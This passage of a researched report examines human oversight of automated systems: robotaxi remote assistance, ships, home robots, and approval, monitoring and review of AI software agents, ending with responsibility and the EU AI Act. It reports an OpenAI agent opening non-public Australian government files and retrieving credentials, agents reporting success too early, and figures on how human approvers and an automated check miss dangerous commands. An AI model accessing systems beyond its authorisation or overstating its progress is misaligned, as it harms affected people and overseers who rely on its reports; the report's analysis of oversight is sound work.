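With 40 machines there is no spare capacity, so the person never catches up after a busy spell.

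The model assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that most are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that one person answers them in order of arrival and never takes a break or slows down. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a machine waiting for help sends no new requests. The queue for 40 real machines would therefore eventually level off, with many of them standing still.

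Machines wait less for help when operators share them, because one person can take the next request while another deals with a long one. Under the same assumptions, the average wait is half a minute when two people share 40 machines, compared with 1.5 minutes when each person has 20 of their own. The drawback is that an operator who shares machines is less likely to know anything about the one that needs help.

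Sharing operators among machines doesn't help much if all the machines need help at the same time. An operator who is busy half the time has no spare time left once requests double. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals in one day but sometimes asked for confirmation first. The spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses.

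The outage also exposed a problem with answering requests in order. Some stranded taxis were blocking others, so helpers might have needed to free the blocking cars first, even if other requests had come in earlier.

### Experiments with several machines

Experiments suggest that people start to make mistakes well before they run out of time. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, with each person controlling 8, 12 or 16. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. The researchers suggested that performance begins to suffer when a person is busy about 70% of the time. In the queue above, that limit would mean 28 machines rather than 40, with an average wait of 3.5 minutes.

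The limit was lower when people had more to do for each machine. Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people search a simulated disaster site with 4, 8 or 12 robots. The people chose the robots' paths and looked for victims through their cameras. Results improved from four robots to eight but got worse from eight to twelve.

Neither number applies directly to a driverless taxi, because its helper doesn't choose its whole route or search its video for victims. The 70% figure is more likely to apply than the number of machines, because it already accounts for how much work each machine creates. But it came from a simulation of military work, so a company would benefit from measuring its own staff's errors at different workloads.

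### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American operators about their remote staff. The table shows their answers, taken from their letters and later replies to his office. No regulator has confirmed these statements.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Typical one-way delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora (lorries) | Advise | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
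| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | Michigan | 100–140 ms (worst case 500) |
| Motional | Approve plans or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
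| Zoox | Suggest a path or assess the scene | United States | Not given (worst case 333 ms) |

Only Tesla described remote driving as part of its service. In its letter, Tesla said staff can take over only after every other option has failed and the car has slowed to 2 mph or less. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

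The companies say their vehicles stay safe if nobody answers. Aurora (2026) told the senator that its lorry would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional may send somebody to the car if a remote agent can't resolve the problem.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. The numbers of agents and vehicles may have changed since then. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the company was in 15 American cities by August, up from six in February.

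That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but agents don't each watch 43 cars. They answer a request and return to a shared pool. Waymo says agents answer the average request within seconds, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before then.

According to the senator's report, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo's staffing figures do give an upper limit on the average amount of help. Seventy people can supply at most 4,200 minutes of help an hour, or 1.4 minutes for each of 3,000 vehicles. Over a week, that comes to less than 1.8 minutes per ride. The average must be lower, because agents take breaks and need spare time to answer quickly, though an individual ride could need much more help.

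Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that the cars have got better at passing such obstacles, although a falling share doesn't prove that the total number of requests has fallen.

Working conditions vary widely. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Answering occasional questions is probably less tiring than watching a road continuously, but a helper who is bored on a quiet night may suddenly have to make a difficult decision within seconds.

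Much of the political argument has been about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote agents. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* (2026) reports Markey's concern that they might receive delayed information or be unfamiliar with American roads. The distance adds a tenth of a second each way, which makes little difference to a question that takes several seconds to answer. Unfamiliarity is the stronger objection, though Waymo says it trains these agents on local US road rules and reserves the most complex cases for staff in the United States.

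### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented failure of remote help involved an agent in Michigan and an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the car approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

The car stopped before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

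These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, and the report doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. The agent might have seen a poor image, misread it or answered too quickly. Waymo assesses its agents partly on handling time, which could encourage haste, though the report doesn't link this to the mistake.

Still, the incident exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance that a vehicle will reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But the Austin car requested help because its system could not confidently identify what was ahead, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. In such cases, the company could have the car send the question to a second person, or stay stopped whenever its sensors suggest there may be a school bus. Either would cause some delay, but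 waiting unnecessarily behind a bus does far less harm than acting on a wrong "No".

Remote staff can't fully explain Waymo's trouble with school buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software. NHTSA later opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator said most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported completing the fix. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

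There is no federal standard for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that the senator had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and was preparing a bill covering where remote staff work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is permitted.

### When somebody has to be there

Remote staff can help after a crash even though they are too slow to prevent one. When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the car braked by itself. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had minor injuries.

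Some problems need a person at the scene. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to move a Waymo car himself. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he needed about 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat and nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes, which is quick for a breakdown but a long delay for an ambulance waiting behind the car.

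### Ships run from the shore

Autonomous ships use both remote control, in which an operator steers the ship in real time, and remote supervision, in which the ship navigates and the operator steps in when necessary. The operator may sit on shore or on another vessel with a crew.

The maritime review by Zhang and colleagues describes two ways to supervise a ship. A backup operator monitors incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator waits until the ship sends a request. The backup operator might notice a mistake that the ship has not detected, but must stay alert through long uneventful hours. The passive operator avoids that strain but depends on the ship to detect its own problems. The review found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

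The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, defines four degrees of autonomy:

1. The ship has automated processes and decision support.
2. People control the ship remotely, with seafarers on board.
3. People control the ship remotely, with nobody on board.
4. The ship is fully autonomous.

Removing the crew moves a ship from the second degree to the third, even if its computers do no more than before. People still monitor a ship of the fourth degree, usually from shore. The organization had planned to adopt a voluntary code for these ships in May 2026.

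Designers can partly restore the view from the bridge for an operator on shore. The review describes drones that fly ahead of the ship and three-dimensional displays that let the operator look around it. These help the operator notice another vessel, but the operator still can't put out a fire in the engine room or free a jammed rudder.

### Household robots with a person behind them

A robot in a home can also have a remote operator. In October 2025, the robot maker 1X opened orders for its $20,000 NEO humanoid and told buyers they could schedule sessions in which its staff would guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. The company said operators would need the owner's permission, and that owners could blur people in the video and put parts of the home off limits.

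These controls matter because a remote operator can't load a dishwasher without seeing the kitchen. Motional, by contrast, says its agents have no access to the cameras or microphones inside its cars. An owner who gives permission for one chore may still not know whether the company will keep the video or who else might watch it. Visitors and children may not know that anyone is watching.

Remote operation can also mislead owners about what the robot can do on its own. At the launch, the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern described a demonstration in which a person controlled the robot throughout. An owner who watches a skilled operator use the robot to handle glasses may trust it with glasses when nobody is operating it. The robot should therefore always show clearly whether a person or its own software is in control.

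## Do the same problems arise when people oversee software agents?

A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools. It might search the web, edit files, run programs and send messages. For example, an agent asked to find out why a website is slow could read the code, try a change, test it and report back.

A person overseeing a software agent has much the same job as a driver using partial automation, but under different conditions. An agent can delete a folder in less than a second, which leaves no time to step in, but the overseer can often restore the folder, while a driver can't undo a collision. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examined about a million actions by agents built on the company's models and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An AI model did the classifying,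 so the figure is rough. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones.

A software agent leaves a written record, but it is usually far longer than anyone wants to read. The consequences of the agent's actions may also be out of sight. A driver can see a barrier getting closer, but someone who asked an agent for a sales report may not see that it overwrote a file while preparing it.

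### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

People oversee agents in three main ways, and each lets mistakes through differently.

| Arrangement | What the overseer does | How a mistake gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before each action | Accepts or rejects what the agent proposes | The overseer clicks "approve" without reading |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | Watches the agent work and stops it if necessary | The action is over before the overseer notices it |
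| Review afterwards | Inspects the finished work | The work looks right, or the harm is already done |

Most of the public data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. It originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

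Anthropic thinks that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent rather than stopped overseeing it. That is plausible, since a person who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But the most common reason for interrupting, to supply technical context or a correction, accounted for only 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. An interruption shows that somebody was there, but people can also watch without interrupting, so a low rate doesn't show a lack of oversight. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in late 2025 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

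People seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

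The approval rate can't show this by itself, because most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful person would approve too. Suppose two people each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous (the numbers are invented):

| | Careful overseer | Careless overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous requests rejected (out of 10) | 9 | 1 |
| Safe requests rejected (out of 990) | 21 | 29 |
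| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

To tell them apart, somebody has to know which requests were dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant some. The test should also include harmless requests, because a person who rejects everything would catch every dangerous one.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

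The automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both allowed 110 commands. Requiring these testers' approval in addition to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline in vigilance among people watching a simulated road, although the testers might instead have learned to expect safe requests.

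This is the best evidence so far that having people approve each action can fail badly, but it probably understates how well people do. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish quickly. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since its agent can work for longer when it doesn't have to wait for approval. The published comparison doesn't report how many safe commands either side rejected.

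The automated check did less well on real cases. According to Anthropic's earlier post, it missed about nine of 52 actions (17%) in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review where a mistake would be very serious. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constantly approving actions doesn't make people safe, but points out that even in the better result, 11% of dangerous actions get through.

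Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the earlier tests. Since dangerous actions are rare, many of its blocks may still be false alarms, but these cause much less trouble than false alarms that a person has to check, because the agent usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user, who serves as a fallback for cases the software couldn't resolve.

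Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. The automated check adds protection for these users, but someone who used to read every request carefully may lose some.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Software companies have long relied on people to review code after it is written. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. AI lets developers propose changes much faster but doesn't speed up the colleague's reading.

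*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of changes per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. AI caused only part of that increase, and the study's main estimate of its effect is a rise of about 1.5 times. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the changes.

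The company's total number of changes grew 3.1 times, because it also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. If these shares all start from the same period, the company's reviewing changed roughly like this:

| For every 100 changes at the start | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
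| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments grew about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer was doing about as much close reading as before. The typical reviewer commented on around three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Automated reviewers did much of the remaining reviewing, and the share of changes they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

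The share of changes that the company accepted fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence against smaller or slower problems. The acceptance rate is a less reliable measure of quality once acceptance has become easier, and developers reverse a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault. A program that mishandles leap years, for example, could work perfectly until 29 February 2028.

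The data can't show whether the missing human reviews would have caught anything. Many of the old reviews may have been formalities, or the automated reviewers may have found what people would have found. Defects may also be building up in code nobody has read. Bug fixes grew faster than changes in general, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The company could find out more by planting harmless, known defects in a random sample of changes and counting how many each kind of review caught.

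Other companies may not follow the same pattern, because this one set no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new programs, where AI helped most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore explain much of the gap.

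Studies differ on how closely people review an agent's work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents received more comments on average than changes written by people. But in the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that a person and an AI had made together closed without any explicit review. Differences in the tasks may explain some of this disagreement, since a one-line correction needs less discussion than a new feature.

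### The Australian government portal

Review afterwards may also come too late. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing the agent internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. The agent was researching an ordinary question about government spending on medicines.

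| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |

These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government later released to parliament. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

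OpenAI found the incident only because it reviewed earlier activity after its agents were involved in another incident in July, at the AI company Hugging Face. The review covered billions of runs. A person reading one run a minute would need about 1,900 years to read a billion, so software has to do most of the searching, and it can find only what somebody has thought to search for. The Australian government's own systems also failed to detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

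OpenAI's account changed even after it had found the incident. Its email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. The company's later statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

Someone who checked only the agent's answer might have seen a plausible spending figure and no sign of how the agent had looked for it. Undo wouldn't have helped either, because an agency can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back what an outsider has already read. Protection against irreversible actions like this has to work before or during the action.

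### Fewer requests about bigger risks

One remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often and only when it matters. An overseer with 200 seconds a day for approvals can spend two seconds on each of 100 requests, or 40 seconds on each of five. Claude Code's users seem to look harder at larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Users probably reject some of those plans because they prefer another approach, not because the plan contains a mistake.

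*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) suggests choosing the type of control by how routine an action is and how much harm it could do. Under this scheme, software could send a medicine reminder by itself and log a dose with an option to undo, but it would need confirmation before changing a prescription.

One study compared three versions of a home medication system with 53 people. The first asked for confirmation before logging a dose, the second logged it automatically but let the user undo the entry, and the third was fully automatic. People found the fully automatic version less disruptive but rated it lower on trust, control and satisfaction. These ratings measure how acceptable people found each version. The study didn't test whether they would notice a wrong entry, which they would have to do before they could undo it.

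Identifying risky actions is also difficult, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes designing approvals around consequences. For example, if an agent is allowed to read a company's salary file and email its staff, a request that reads "Send email?" looks routine even when the email contains salaries. An overseer could see the problem if the request instead read "Send 40 people's salaries to everyone in the sales team?"

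### Previews, undo and evidence

A preview can show what an agent will change, but an overseer also needs to know what the agent should leave alone. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, give the example of postponing a briefing by a day. The calendar and the team announcement have to change, while a flight booking must stay the same. Their prototype, TaskVM, displays side by side what the user wants, what must not change and what the applications currently show.

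Before TaskVM marks a task as complete, a separate AI verifier checks fresh images of the screen, because agents often report success too early. TaskVM also labels each action by what the user could do about it later. Moving a calendar entry is reversible, but a correction can only partly compensate for sending the wrong announcement. Some effects have no remedy. When the user previews an undo, TaskVM warns about changes it can't repair automatically.

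In an experiment with 37 people, TaskVM made users feel more able to recover from problems than a chat interface did, and they trusted the agent more. The researchers replayed the same actions with both interfaces, so the agent was no better with TaskVM. The extra trust is justified if users really can recover from more mistakes, but it might lead them to check less even if they only feel that they can. In a separate automated test of 36 tasks, the TaskVM prototype kept to users' conditions better than ordinary agents, but needed more computing.

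Shorter records linked to evidence could help people review an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work from a long list of its steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster, though this doesn't mean they found more of them.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also ask for help before it acts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches.

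People seem to want software agents to pause when there is a real choice to make. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate websites, including sites designed to manipulate customers, for example by preselecting a costly option. One agent asked for confirmation before placing an order but chose between several acceptable products by itself. This frustrated participants, who wanted it to stop and let them choose. Overseeing the agent helped somewhat but was demanding. People had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they became less aware of the manipulative designs.

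Like displays of uncertainty, questions don't help with problems the machine hasn't recognised. The agent in Australia carried on without asking anyone. A question also helps only if the answer is right, and the remote helper in Austin wrongly answered "No" when asked about the school bus.

### What carries over from physical machines?

Researchers have tested some of the older findings on software agents, but other parts of the comparison are still assumptions.

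| Finding from physical automation | Evidence with software agents |
| --- | --- |
| People miss rare failures of a machine that usually works | Tested with planted commands |
| People detect fewer failures as time passes | One test, which doesn't establish the cause |
| People check less when they have more to do | Field data on code reviewers, but no controlled test |
| A separate display can draw attention away from the task | Reported in a study of agents that use websites |
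| People cope worse with a breakdown after more automation | Assumed |
| Skills fade when a machine does the work | Assumed, apart from early studies of developers |
| Taking over requires time to understand the situation | Assumed |

Overseers may also be unaware that their attention has slipped. In interviews and other preliminary work with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that they could later describe overseeing an AI less closely but often hadn't noticed it at the time. A company therefore can't find out how well its staff check an agent just by asking them.

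The driving research on takeover time probably applies least directly. An agent can usually wait while a person works out what has happened, so the person rarely has only ten seconds to take over. But someone who takes over a half-finished program after an agent has worked on it all night still has to understand what the agent did and why. That might take hours, and the person may be tempted to let the agent carry on instead.

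## Who is responsible when the overseer fails?

Someone who lets an agent carry on because checking its work would take hours may still get the blame if the work is wrong. Whether that is fair depends on what that person and the people who designed the agent and the job could each have done about it.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thought operators absorb blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

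Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from an indirect reading, which was wrong, and they shut off pumps that would have helped. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed "human error", mostly meaning the operators' errors rather than the designers' or managers'.

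Elish makes a similar argument about Air France 447. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer mistake. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and that months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. She therefore expects misplaced blame mainly just after a well-publicised accident. Her argument is about public perceptions rather than legal liability, and a few chosen cases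 can't show how common such blame is.

### The Tempe crash

One of her cases was still unfolding when she wrote. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

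The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
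| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision and held back the brakes for 1 second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Steered left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

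The delay by itself may have mattered less than it seems. The recorded speeds put the car about 22.3 metres from Herzberg when it recognised the danger, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If it had immediately braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph

But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

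Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving was probably more important. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research centre restaged the crash with a dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

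Vasquez had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Investigators found that she had a clear view and that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. That is short, but probably enough for somebody already watching the road. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, while a television show streamed on her account.

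Her lawyers gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. In either version she wasn't watching the road, but if she was reading work messages, Uber had a larger part in distracting her.

Uber had also made Vasquez's job harder. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash.

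The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The agency investigates causes and doesn't assign legal fault.

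Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber, and it found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the office gave no further explanation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, recounts that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

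Elish's argument fits this outcome better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by doing her job, so it was reasonable to blame her. But Uber's managers could have prevented it too, and her failure doesn't lessen theirs. Prosecutors may have had good legal reasons for charging only her, but that is hard to tell without an explanation.

### The Benavides verdict

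A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

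Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had settled separately. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so further rulings may follow.

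The verdict shows that a driver who makes an obvious mistake doesn't always bear all the blame. A manufacturer that can foresee drivers looking away may have to design for it. But this was one jury's judgement on one set of facts, and the 33% doesn't measure how much of the crash Tesla caused. The crash might not have happened if either McGee or Tesla had acted differently.

### Meaningful human control

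Courts usually assign responsibility after somebody has been harmed. "Meaningful human control" is a standard that designers can apply beforehand. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 in a report on autonomous weapons, according to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it two conditions:

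- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** its conduct can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

They based these conditions on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, as Liu and Xu explain it, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. Neither condition requires somebody to be at the controls, so a lift can meet both without an operator. Somebody who approves every action without understanding any of them may still meet neither.

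The Uber software failed the tracking condition in Tempe. Everyone involved had a strong reason not to hit a pedestrian, whether or not she was on a crosswalk. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators for people crossing elsewhere. But the software couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only if it kept recognising her as a pedestrian. It did respond to another human reason, the wish to avoid unnecessary hard braking. An attentive operator could have made up for the software's failure, so the car and operator together met the condition only while the operator was watching.

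The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. She knew that watching the road was her job. But she hadn't designed the braking delay or switched off Volvo's system. The engineers who made those choices relied on her to handle emergencies, and the manager in charge of safety had no experience in safety management. Several people understood part of the risk, but it isn't clear that anyone understood all of it and accepted responsibility.

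This analysis shows where control was missing more clearly than charging one person does. But it doesn't show how to divide blame or compensation, and Liu and Xu note that there is still no agreed definition lawmakers could apply directly.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these ideas into law. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

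- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Most of the legal burden therefore falls on the developer and the organisation rather than the overseer.

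These duties don't apply yet. The first were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 won't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules.

The requirement about automation bias may achieve little by itself, because training and instructions don't prevent the bias. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

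### Green's objection

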